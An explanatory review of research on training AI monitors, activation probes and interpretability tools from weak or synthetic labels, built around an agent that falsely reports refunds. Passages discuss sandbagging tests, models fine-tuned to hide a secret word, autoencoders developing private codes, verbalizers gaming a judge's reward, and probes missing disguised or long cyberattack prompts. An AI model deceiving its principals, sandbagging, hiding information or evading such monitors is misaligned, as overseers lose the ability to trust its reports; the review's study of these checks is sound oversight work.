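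They suggest developing both on stand-in tasks with known answers. One option is a problem that is easy for a specialist but hard for other people, so the specialist can supply the trusted labels while the others act as fallible supervisors. Another is a finished research project whose results came out after the model's training data ended. The trusted labels then come from a different task, and what works on that task may not work on the real one. For example, the filter that picked out correct chess moves so well did little better than guessing on exam questions.

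Agents have already done well where success is measurable. Anthropic found that they could reduce ten known failures, such as deception, while preserving the model's abilities, and that their methods beat the ideas of experienced human researchers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) warns that this may not extend to the hard-to-supervise work that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Jan Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that automation is arriving through small improvements, so safeguards can develop along with it, but he accepts that fuzzy tasks could become the bottleneck. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science, and less hopeful about other kinds.

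A reader raised another objection in the comments on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong summary of the paper. The reader expects people to trust AI-written research less from the start, so millions of plausible AI papers might change minds only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity, not false confidence. This is a fair objection to the idea that errors will spread unnoticed, but deciding how much less to trust the research requires estimating how often it is wrong, which again takes trusted labels.

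Another commenter, who tests physical AI systems, thinks the problem is narrower than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them their tests cover and check the system's behaviour in each. Ordinary tests with clear answers can then catch many failures. The commenter accepts that this approach can't show whether a test is relevant to alignment, or help with a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

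A third reply is an analogy with the pricing of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts used data from years in which house prices had only risen to estimate how likely loans were to default together. If they had withheld some of that data as a test set, their models would probably have passed, because the withheld data included no fall in prices either.

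## Can a probe or monitor outperform the model that labelled its data?

A probe can be more accurate than the model that labelled its training data, for the same reasons that any student model can outperform its teacher. Few studies have checked this, because most test the probe against labels from that same model. In the clearest test against human labels, a fine-tuned detector did worse than the model that labelled its data.

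### From invented messages to a monitor

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, followed the usual steps to detect conversations in which an AI's mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice.

1. GPT-4o invented pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and wrote messages that a user might send in each.
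2. GPT-4o also scored each message from 1 to 10 for how much was at stake. The researchers dropped messages with middling scores or low confidence, which left about 8,000.
3. They ran the messages through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the activations at one of its 80 layers.
4. They trained a probe to predict the labels from those activations.

If **a**ⱼ is the list of activations at the *j*th of *n* tokens, the simplest such probe computes

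score = σ(**w** · (**a**₁ + … + **a**ₙ)/*n* + *b*)

where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An *attention probe* replaces the plain average with a weighted one, so that it can concentrate on the tokens that matter.

The monitored model already computes the activations that the probe reads, so running the probe takes about a millionth as much compute as running a language model monitor. The company could train a probe on its customer-service agent's activations, using the 10,000 weak labels it already has.

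The labels can also come from a rule. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), researchers trained rating probes by labelling strong models' responses as good and weak models' responses as bad, after finding that human votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, were too weak a signal.

### What activations can add

A model's activations may hold information that its answers don't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) had 50 open-weight models choose the better of two responses, on a test designed so that the worse response looks better. The models' choices matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations reached 84.6%.

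Part of that gain came from length, since always picking the shorter response scores 79.9% on this test. When the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The gain was smaller across eight benchmarks, where the probes averaged 72.1% and the models' own choices averaged 62.5%. When models scored one response at a time against a rubric, the probes had no advantage.

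These probes were trained on human labels, however. More than half of the models' own choices were wrong on the first test, so a probe trained on those choices would probably have learned to prefer the worse response. Mukherjee and Sitaram also located the internal pathways that carry the models' biases towards responses of certain lengths or in certain positions. A probe can therefore detect both the right answer and the labeler's bias from activations.

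### Does a small probe resist bad labels?

A probe is small for a neural network, but it often has enough parameters to memorise its labels. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, and a linear probe on that many features can usually fit any yes/no labels on up to 8,193 examples. The high-stakes training set was about that size. Such a probe avoids memorising random errors mostly through early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

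Simple probes seem to transfer better than larger ones. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers and found that larger probes added little when the activations were already informative. The larger probes generally did worse on new kinds of data.

But a simple probe can still learn a simple bias. In the high-stakes training data, a classifier that saw only which words a message contained could predict 88.9% of GPT-4o's labels. The probe learned some of these associations between words and labels. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and its rating changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound", which GPT-4o had used to write low-stakes messages, sometimes lowered the probe's score for a serious situation.

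### A probe that does the labelling

A probe can also supply weak labels for another model. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs of responses, where each label marked the better response. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs. The table shows how often each method chose the same response as the original labels, in percent, on three preference datasets:

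| Labelling method | HH-RLHF | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen3 0.6B | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Probe on Qwen3 0.6B | 57.7 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B fine-tuned on the same 500 pairs | 56.5 | 85.5 | 57.2 |
| Asking Qwen3 14B | 47.2 | 89.9 | 71.2 |

The probe was clearly better than asking the small model, but on two of the datasets a larger model did well enough without one. People agree with each other only about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF, so 57.7% is better than it looks.

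Models trained on the probe's 50,000 labels beat models trained directly on the 500 original ones. This result is weaker evidence because the judge was another language model, Qwen2.5 14B. The comparison used HH-RLHF, where the newer Qwen3 14B matched the original labels no more often than chance.

### A detector that lost to its labeler

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a benchmark that includes both noisy and carefully checked labels. Three language models answered questions about documents. Two to six people checked each sentence of an answer against the document, and about 35% of the answers contained something the document contradicted or didn't support.

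The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B to detect these answers, using five versions of the training labels. It read the text itself, so it was a detector but not a probe. They tested every version on the final human labels:

| Training labels | Share of labels wrong | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | treated as 0% | 72.7% | 0.663 |
| Language model judge | 25% | 70.1% | 0.643 |
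| All dissenting labels from chosen annotators | 15% | 69.8% | 0.638 |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 15% | 68.4% | 0.632 |
| Randomly flipped labels | 15% | 73.2% | 0.631 |

The judge itself was 74.9% accurate, with an F1 of 0.694. The detector trained on its labels was 4.8 points less accurate than the judge, and even the detector trained on human labels was 2.2 points less accurate. The performance gap recovered makes sense only when the ceiling, here the detector trained on human labels, is more accurate than the labeler. In this case the formula would divide one shortfall by another, (70.1 − 74.9)/(72.7 − 74.9), and give about 2.2, which could be mistaken for a great success.

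Mistral 7B is much weaker than the judge, so this result doesn't rule out a gain for a probe on a stronger model's activations. It also doesn't show whether random label flips or errors related to an example's content are worse. According to the paper's introduction, content-related errors do significant harm, but in the results section the researchers found no significant difference between the two. Random flips gave the highest accuracy and the lowest F1, partly because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to maximise F1.

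TRIVIA+ shows more clearly how testing on weak labels can mislead. When Chen and colleagues gave the judge three worked examples and scored it against its own original labels, it appeared to be 93.0% accurate, but its true accuracy was 73.8%. The detector trained on human labels appeared to be 68.5% accurate, but its true accuracy was 72.7%. Testing on the judge's labels therefore increased the judge's lead over the detector from 1.1 points to 24.5.

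Random errors in the test labels would have been much easier to allow for. With 15% of the labels flipped at random, the disagreement identity predicts that a judge with 73.8% accuracy will match 66.7% of them. The researchers measured 65.6%.

### Tests that the labeler also marks

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probe on six existing text datasets, including medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful replies. Its average AUROC was above 0.91. At a 1% false alarm rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model monitor caught 55%.

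GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so it would have scored 100% by definition, and the test could not have shown the probe outperforming it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may simply have learned what GPT-4o labels as "high-stakes". The probe improved when they added as few as 32 examples from the datasets it would be tested on, but GPT-4o had labelled those examples too, so some of the improvement could come from imitating GPT-4o more closely.

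The researchers also labelled a small sample themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. If all their errors were independent, the agreement formula for three labellers would put GPT-4o's accuracy at about 99% and each person's at about 87%. Those agreement rates are uncertain by roughly 9 and 14 points, respectively, and GPT-4o had removed the cases it found ambiguous. Still, if its labels were that accurate on clear cases, the probe had very few errors to correct.

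Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on a language model judge's labels were better than probes trained on labels based on word overlap with a reference answer. But they also used the judge's labels as the standard of correctness, so the comparison can't show whether any probe was more accurate than the judge.

### A rule that needs no activations

A probe should also be compared with the simplest rule that might do its job. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to find the step at which a model's attempt at a maths problem became unrecoverable. To label that step, they restarted the model 4 to 16 times from each of many points in its reasoning and had a program grade the final answers.

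For Qwen3 4B, a probe trained on these labels came within two steps of the labelled step in 46.3% of cases. A rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through the reasoning did so in 46.9%, and the probe didn't beat it in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one of two set-ups.

Noise in the labels may have made the probe look worse than it was. If 20% of restarts from a step would succeed, there is still about a 17% chance that eight restarts all fail, which makes the step look hopeless. The grader also marked some correct answers wrong, for example when the model wrote "true" and the answer key had "yes". The researchers trained their probes on these labels, but correcting the labels afterwards changed the reported results by less than 2 percentage points, so the grading errors don't explain the probe's failure.

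### How many invented examples does a probe need?

Whether a probe can outperform the model that labelled its data depends on how much it learns from one kind of example about the others. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) had four language models write training conversations for three probes, which had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that followed the user's instructions.

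With 80 examples, the first two probes came within a few hundredths of the AUROC they reached with 590. Cutting the examples from 590 to 80 lowered the instruction probe's AUROC by as much as 0.21. Yet within any single kind of conversation, all three probes typically made half of their eventual improvement with only about 7 to 11 examples.

The difference came from how well each probe generalized to kinds of conversation it wasn't trained on. A high-stakes probe trained on one kind of generated conversation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, but an instruction probe had 0.80. A model can fail to follow instructions in unrelated ways, such as refusing without good reason or contradicting a document it was given, so an instruction probe needs training examples of each.

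The company could run the same check on invented transcripts before it has any real ones. If a probe trained on hotels and flights does badly on loyalty points, the company should generate examples about loyalty points instead of more about hotels. The company can't tell from this check whether the labels are right. Checkervarty's test labels also came from language models, and were partly verified by hand for two of the three concepts. The study doesn't compare the probes with the models that labelled their training data.

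### When bad transcripts are rare

So far, about half of the company's transcripts have contained a false report. Suppose instead that only 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and that the labeler catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

| | Labeler flags it | Labeler doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad transcripts | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 good transcripts | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. The labels are 95% accurate overall, but labelling every transcript good would be 99% accurate.

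If the errors are random, a student can still learn a lot from these labels. A transcript with probability *p* of being bad gets a flag with probability 0.05 + 0.85*p*, which exceeds one half when *p* is above 0.53. So a student that fits all 10,000 labels well and can tell good transcripts from bad ones will flag nearly the right transcripts, even though 85% of the flags it learned from were wrong.

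Balancing the training set makes patterned errors much more dangerous. Suppose the company trains on all 585 flagged transcripts and a random 585 (6.2%) of the 9,415 unflagged ones. Suppose also that the labeler wrongly flags 10% of good transcripts in which the agent apologises. Out of 1,000 of these, the training set will include all 100 flagged ones but only about 56 of the 900 unflagged ones. Most transcripts with apologies in the training set are then flagged, so the student learns to flag apologies.

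The same happens to any recognisable kind of good transcript that the labeler flags more than about 5.9% of the time. In the full dataset, the labeler would have to flag more than half of the transcripts of that kind for this to happen. Giving flagged transcripts more weight in the loss has the same effect as balancing.

The best use of trusted labels here is to check the transcripts that the labeler flagged. Checking all 585 would correct 495 errors and leave only 10, the bad transcripts that the labeler missed. The 495 false alarms would become useful examples of good transcripts that look bad. Checking 585 randomly chosen transcripts would turn up only about six bad ones.

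### Training on a few verified cases

A company that has found only a few bad transcripts can still train a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples of spam emails or dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of positives and negatives, and raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for the best probes. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared.

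This suits the rare-event case because random transcripts are nearly all good, so the company can label them "good" without checking. Of 1,750 unchecked transcripts, about 17 would be bad. If the company also has 10 verified bad transcripts and gives the two classes equal total weight, each verified transcript counts 175 times as much as an unchecked one, so the bad transcripts labelled "good" do little harm.

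Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write extra spam based on the real examples. Doubling the spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned GPT-4o mini's style. Probes trained with the extra negatives caught slightly less spam in text messages, which they hadn't trained on. Spam is also an easy concept for these models, and half of each test set was spam, so the results don't show how many false alarms a company would see in ordinary traffic.

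### Setting the alarm

Weak labels can also mislead a company about where to set an alarm threshold. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 bad transcripts, but measured against the labeler's 585 flags, it would seem to catch only 15%. If the company lowered the threshold until the detector caught 90% of the transcripts the labeler flagged, at least 437 of its alarms would be false.

With trusted labels, the company can calculate what an alarm is worth. If a share π of transcripts is bad, and the monitor flags a share *r* of the bad ones and *f* of the good ones, then

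share of alarms that are right = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

If 1% of transcripts are bad (π = 1%), a monitor with the high-stakes probe's 43% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate would be right about 30% of the time when it raises an alarm. A monitor that catches 90% of bad transcripts can flag at most 0.9% of good ones if at least half of its alarms are to be right.

The company can put an upper limit on the false alarm rate, *f*, without any labels. If about 99% of all traffic is good and the monitor flags 0.3% of all traffic, *f* can't be much above 0.3%. People need to check only the flagged transcripts to find out how many are false alarms. To estimate what the monitor misses, they still need some known bad transcripts or a check of unflagged ones.

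In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because attacks are rare, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks when choosing a threshold. Their work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attacks and the harmless requests that resemble them, while the longer conversations were synthetic.

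On the weighted measure, the main probe had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite, though the margins of error were wide. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as these models. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, while Flash missed 21%. None of these models had labelled the expert data, so the comparison doesn't show whether a probe can outperform the model that labelled its data.

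Even with good labels, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. The main probe, which uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed 3%.

When the researchers sent the language model Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error overlapped. But if the company trains its probe on one model's labels and then sends doubtful cases to that same model, neither will catch the mistakes the probe has copied.

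## What if the labels are explanations of a model's internals?

A probe reads one property its builders chose in advance. Researchers also want to know what a part of a network represents without choosing a property first, so they have a language model describe that part in words. People then train other models on these descriptions or rely on them when auditing a model. But no one has a record of a neuron's true description to check them against.

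Many of these descriptions are of *features*, which are directions in a model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* finds features by learning to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions. It doesn't name the features, so somebody has to do that afterwards.

### Scoring a description by its predictions

A language model labels a feature by reading the passages on which the feature is most active and describing what they have in common. A good description should let a reader predict where else the feature will be active, so researchers score descriptions by how accurate those predictions are.

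In *simulation scoring*, a second model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Suppose a feature in the company's agent responds whenever the agent reports that something is finished. The describing model happened to see only passages about refunds, so it wrote "completed refunds". On one sentence, the activations might be:

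| | Your | refund | has | gone | through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predicted from the description | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The correlation is 0.91, so the description looks excellent even though it is too narrow. It fails on the sentence "Your seat is now confirmed", where the actual activations are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7 but the second model predicts 0 for every word because the sentence doesn't mention a refund. Across both sentences, the correlation falls to 0.59.

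*Detection scoring* is simpler. A judge reads the description and predicts which passages activate the feature. Given the description "completed refunds", the judge correctly sorts five passages about completed refunds from five about baggage limits. If the test also includes five reports of completed seat changes, which activate the feature too, the judge gets only 10 of 15 right.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the naming of neurons in GPT-2. They acknowledged that the score can't distinguish what a direction does from something that tends to occur with it, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A useful test therefore needs passages for which rival descriptions lead to different predictions. The score also depends on the second model, which may interpret a correct description wrongly.

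### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used feature descriptions as training labels. Their explainer receives a feature's direction in place of a word and learns to write its description. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of automatically written descriptions. The table shows simulation scores, as correlations multiplied by 100, for explainers of Llama-3.1-8B:

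| Source of the description | New features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the most similar feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Neuronpedia's own label | 43.3 | – | – |

Llama's descriptions of new features scored slightly higher than Neuronpedia's, even though Llama had trained on labels of that kind. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the model that made the predictions had also trained on Neuronpedia labels. But when Li and colleagues read 100 descriptions that a judge had rated as completely unlike the Neuronpedia label, they blamed the explainer for only 27. Most of the others involved a faulty label, inconsistent judging or a feature that was rarely active.

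Llama was also better than Qwen at explaining Llama's internals, and needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score against the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score. Llama's advantage may come largely from having the same internal representations as the model it explains. When the researchers first taught the 70-billion-parameter Llama to translate the smaller model's activations into its own, its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8.

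Li and colleagues also trained explainers on labels that came directly from experiments. They replaced some of a model's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the model's answer changed and to what. These labels are correct because they record what happened. Qwen learned to predict the exact outcome of such experiments on itself 64.0% of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's outcomes 54.1% of the time. But Qwen still scored 59.9% when the researchers withheld the activation, so it could work out most of the answers from the rest of the question.

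### Activation Oracles

An *Activation Oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a model's hidden instructions, such as what tone it should adopt. A language model that could read the instructions wrote the answers.
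- Yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. The text itself supplies the answer.

The prediction task makes up about 60% of the examples. The way the researchers built each of these examples determines its correct label. Adding this task improved most results, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

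The tests also had answers known by construction. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without outputting it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, but it identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks. They were less reliable at recovering facts about invented people from a model that had learned those facts in fine-tuning. When the prompt contained only the person's name, accuracy was about 14% for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

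A label can be correct about the text and still be a poor label for an activation. If an activation doesn't contain the preceding 20 tokens, training an oracle to predict them from it rewards good guessing. The oracle may also make inferences that the other model didn't make. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of a model that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer that itself and attribute it to the model.

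*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the released oracles often gave answers too vague to prove wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed. It attributes many apparent successes to *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. Secret-word tests partly guard against this because the word isn't in the text.

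Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced some of these faults to the questions about hidden instructions, whose answers often can't be read from the activations. They had a newer language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part, to be answered using activations from the first. This was the largest single improvement they found, raising a benchmark score from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. A language model still wrote the questions, but the second part of the reasoning gave it something definite to ask about.

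The improved oracles still invented answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer.

### Explanations that rebuild an activation

A *natural-language autoencoder* needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. The usual measure of success is

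fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

Claude Opus 4.5 first reads passages and writes what a model might be thinking about at the end of each. Both copies learn from these summaries, which gives a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4, and later training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Although the summaries are weak labels, the reconstruction error is measured exactly.

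But a good reconstruction doesn't require a true explanation. Suppose there are only two activations, one for honest refund reports and one for false ones. The verbalizer writes "a recipe for soup" for the first and "a recipe for bread" for the second. The reconstructor learns which phrase goes with which activation and recovers both perfectly. Šekrst and Geld describe this as identifying an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose explanations could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

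Real explanations contain much useful information and many false details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. From the explanation alone, a language model could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. But between 76% and 93% of the explanations' claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Some of those claims could still be true of the model's internal state, which can't be checked against the source text.

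More training doesn't reliably fix this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, but when Lek and colleagues retrained the method on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which different starting summaries led to similar reconstruction accuracy but explanations that differed greatly in plausibility. The reconstruction score therefore doesn't reliably correct bad starting labels.

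*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested individual claims in explanations by replacing each with a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. In a released autoencoder, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test misses some information known to be there. Most of the reconstruction score seems to come from the overall gist of the explanation.

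Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five ordinary runs, the two copies developed private codes made of false wording that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. The codes mostly stopped working with a separately trained reconstructor, while true claims kept their effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes, because paraphrasing or translating an explanation barely harmed the reconstruction. But a paraphrase keeps any false claims, so this test could miss such codes.

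Testing whether an edited explanation can change the model's output is a stronger check than rebuilding the activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the explanation of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the explanation into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This test doesn't depend on whether the explanation sounds right. It shows that the activation influences the rhyme, but not that every claim in the explanation is true.

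*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used facts from existing records to test whether explanations reveal things that a model can't report. Qwen3-8B usually estimated a book's date more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. Every test score improved during the first 100 training steps, but some, including the score for dating books, then fell even as the reconstruction kept improving.

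Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded the verbalizer for true claims, as judged by a language model. This substantially reduced false claims, but prolonged training made the explanations vague and full of hedges, which are harder for a judge to mark as false. They therefore used the judge only for the last 50 steps. The judge's reward is another weak label, and the verbalizer had learned to earn it without being more informative.

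### A program as the labeler

The research organisation Transluce plans to avoid written explanations as the main source of labels. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model on the results of many experiments on the AI system it will oversee. Each experiment is a Python program that can change the system's input, activations or weights and records what happens. The oversight model learns to predict some of a program's outputs from the others, and later learns to turn ordinary questions into programs.

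Steinhardt argues that such training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program gives the true output. This is right about the program's output. If the program records that a system answered "Rome", the system did give that answer. The record is correct even when the experiment is badly designed, so Transluce can generate a huge variety of programs without asking anyone to label their outputs.

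The example program in the plan tests whether the system is sandbagging, or hiding its abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks. The system attempts each task twice, once with a notice that this is a safety evaluation and once without. Qwen3-32B rates the skill shown in each reply from 0 to 10, and the program records whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the notice.

Suppose the system's answers are equally correct whether or not it sees the notice, but shorter when it does, and Qwen takes off two points for brevity. The program accurately records a drop in Qwen's ratings, but the system isn't sandbagging. The labels are free of error only if we want to know Qwen's opinion. An oversight model trained on many such results would learn to predict when Qwen will give lower ratings, and would mistake those lower ratings for sandbagging when asked about it.

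Random variation in the ratings is less of a problem than Qwen's bias against short answers, which more runs won't remove. Suppose the true average drop is 1 point and ratings have a standard deviation of 3. With 20 independent replies in each condition, the measured drop will exceed 1.5 points in about 30% of runs. Individual results will differ, but the oversight model can learn that 30% probability over many runs.

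For coding tasks, the program could run the replies against unit tests instead of asking Qwen. The result would then correctly show which tests the code passed, which is a closer measure of skill. It still wouldn't show why performance fell, since the notice might have made the system cautious or confused it. At the end of Steinhardt's plan, a person runs the program and examines the data. That person could catch such errors by reading the replies and not just the recorded drop.

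### Construction or opinion

A label by construction is correct about something definite, though that may not be what we care about. We can get labels that address our question directly by asking for a labeler's opinion, but the labeler may make the same mistake every time.

| Label | What makes it correct | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The next words in a text | The text | The activation may not contain them |
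| A secret word | Researchers trained it into the model | Secrets that arise in ordinary training may look different |
| The answer after changing an activation | The result of the experiment | The change may have affected more than one concept |
| A judge's rating | The judge gave it | The judge may have misread the reply |
| A written description | Nothing checks it directly | Another description may predict just as well |

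Suppose the company wants to know whether its agent *knows* that a refund has failed when it tells a customer otherwise. The company can insert failed refund calls into half of its test conversations, so it knows which logs contain a failure. A tool trained on these labels can learn to detect failures, but the agent itself might not have registered them. The company can also replace the agent's activations with those from a successful refund and record whether its report to the customer changes. If the report changes, it depends on something in those activations. The company still has to judge whether that counts as "knowledge" and whether inserted failures resemble natural ones.

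The company therefore can't avoid opinion altogether, but it can limit how much depends on it. It can train the tool mostly on the logs and the results of the swaps, and use written answers mainly to teach it how to respond to ordinary questions. The trusted labels are then best used to check whether the experiments measure what the questions are about.
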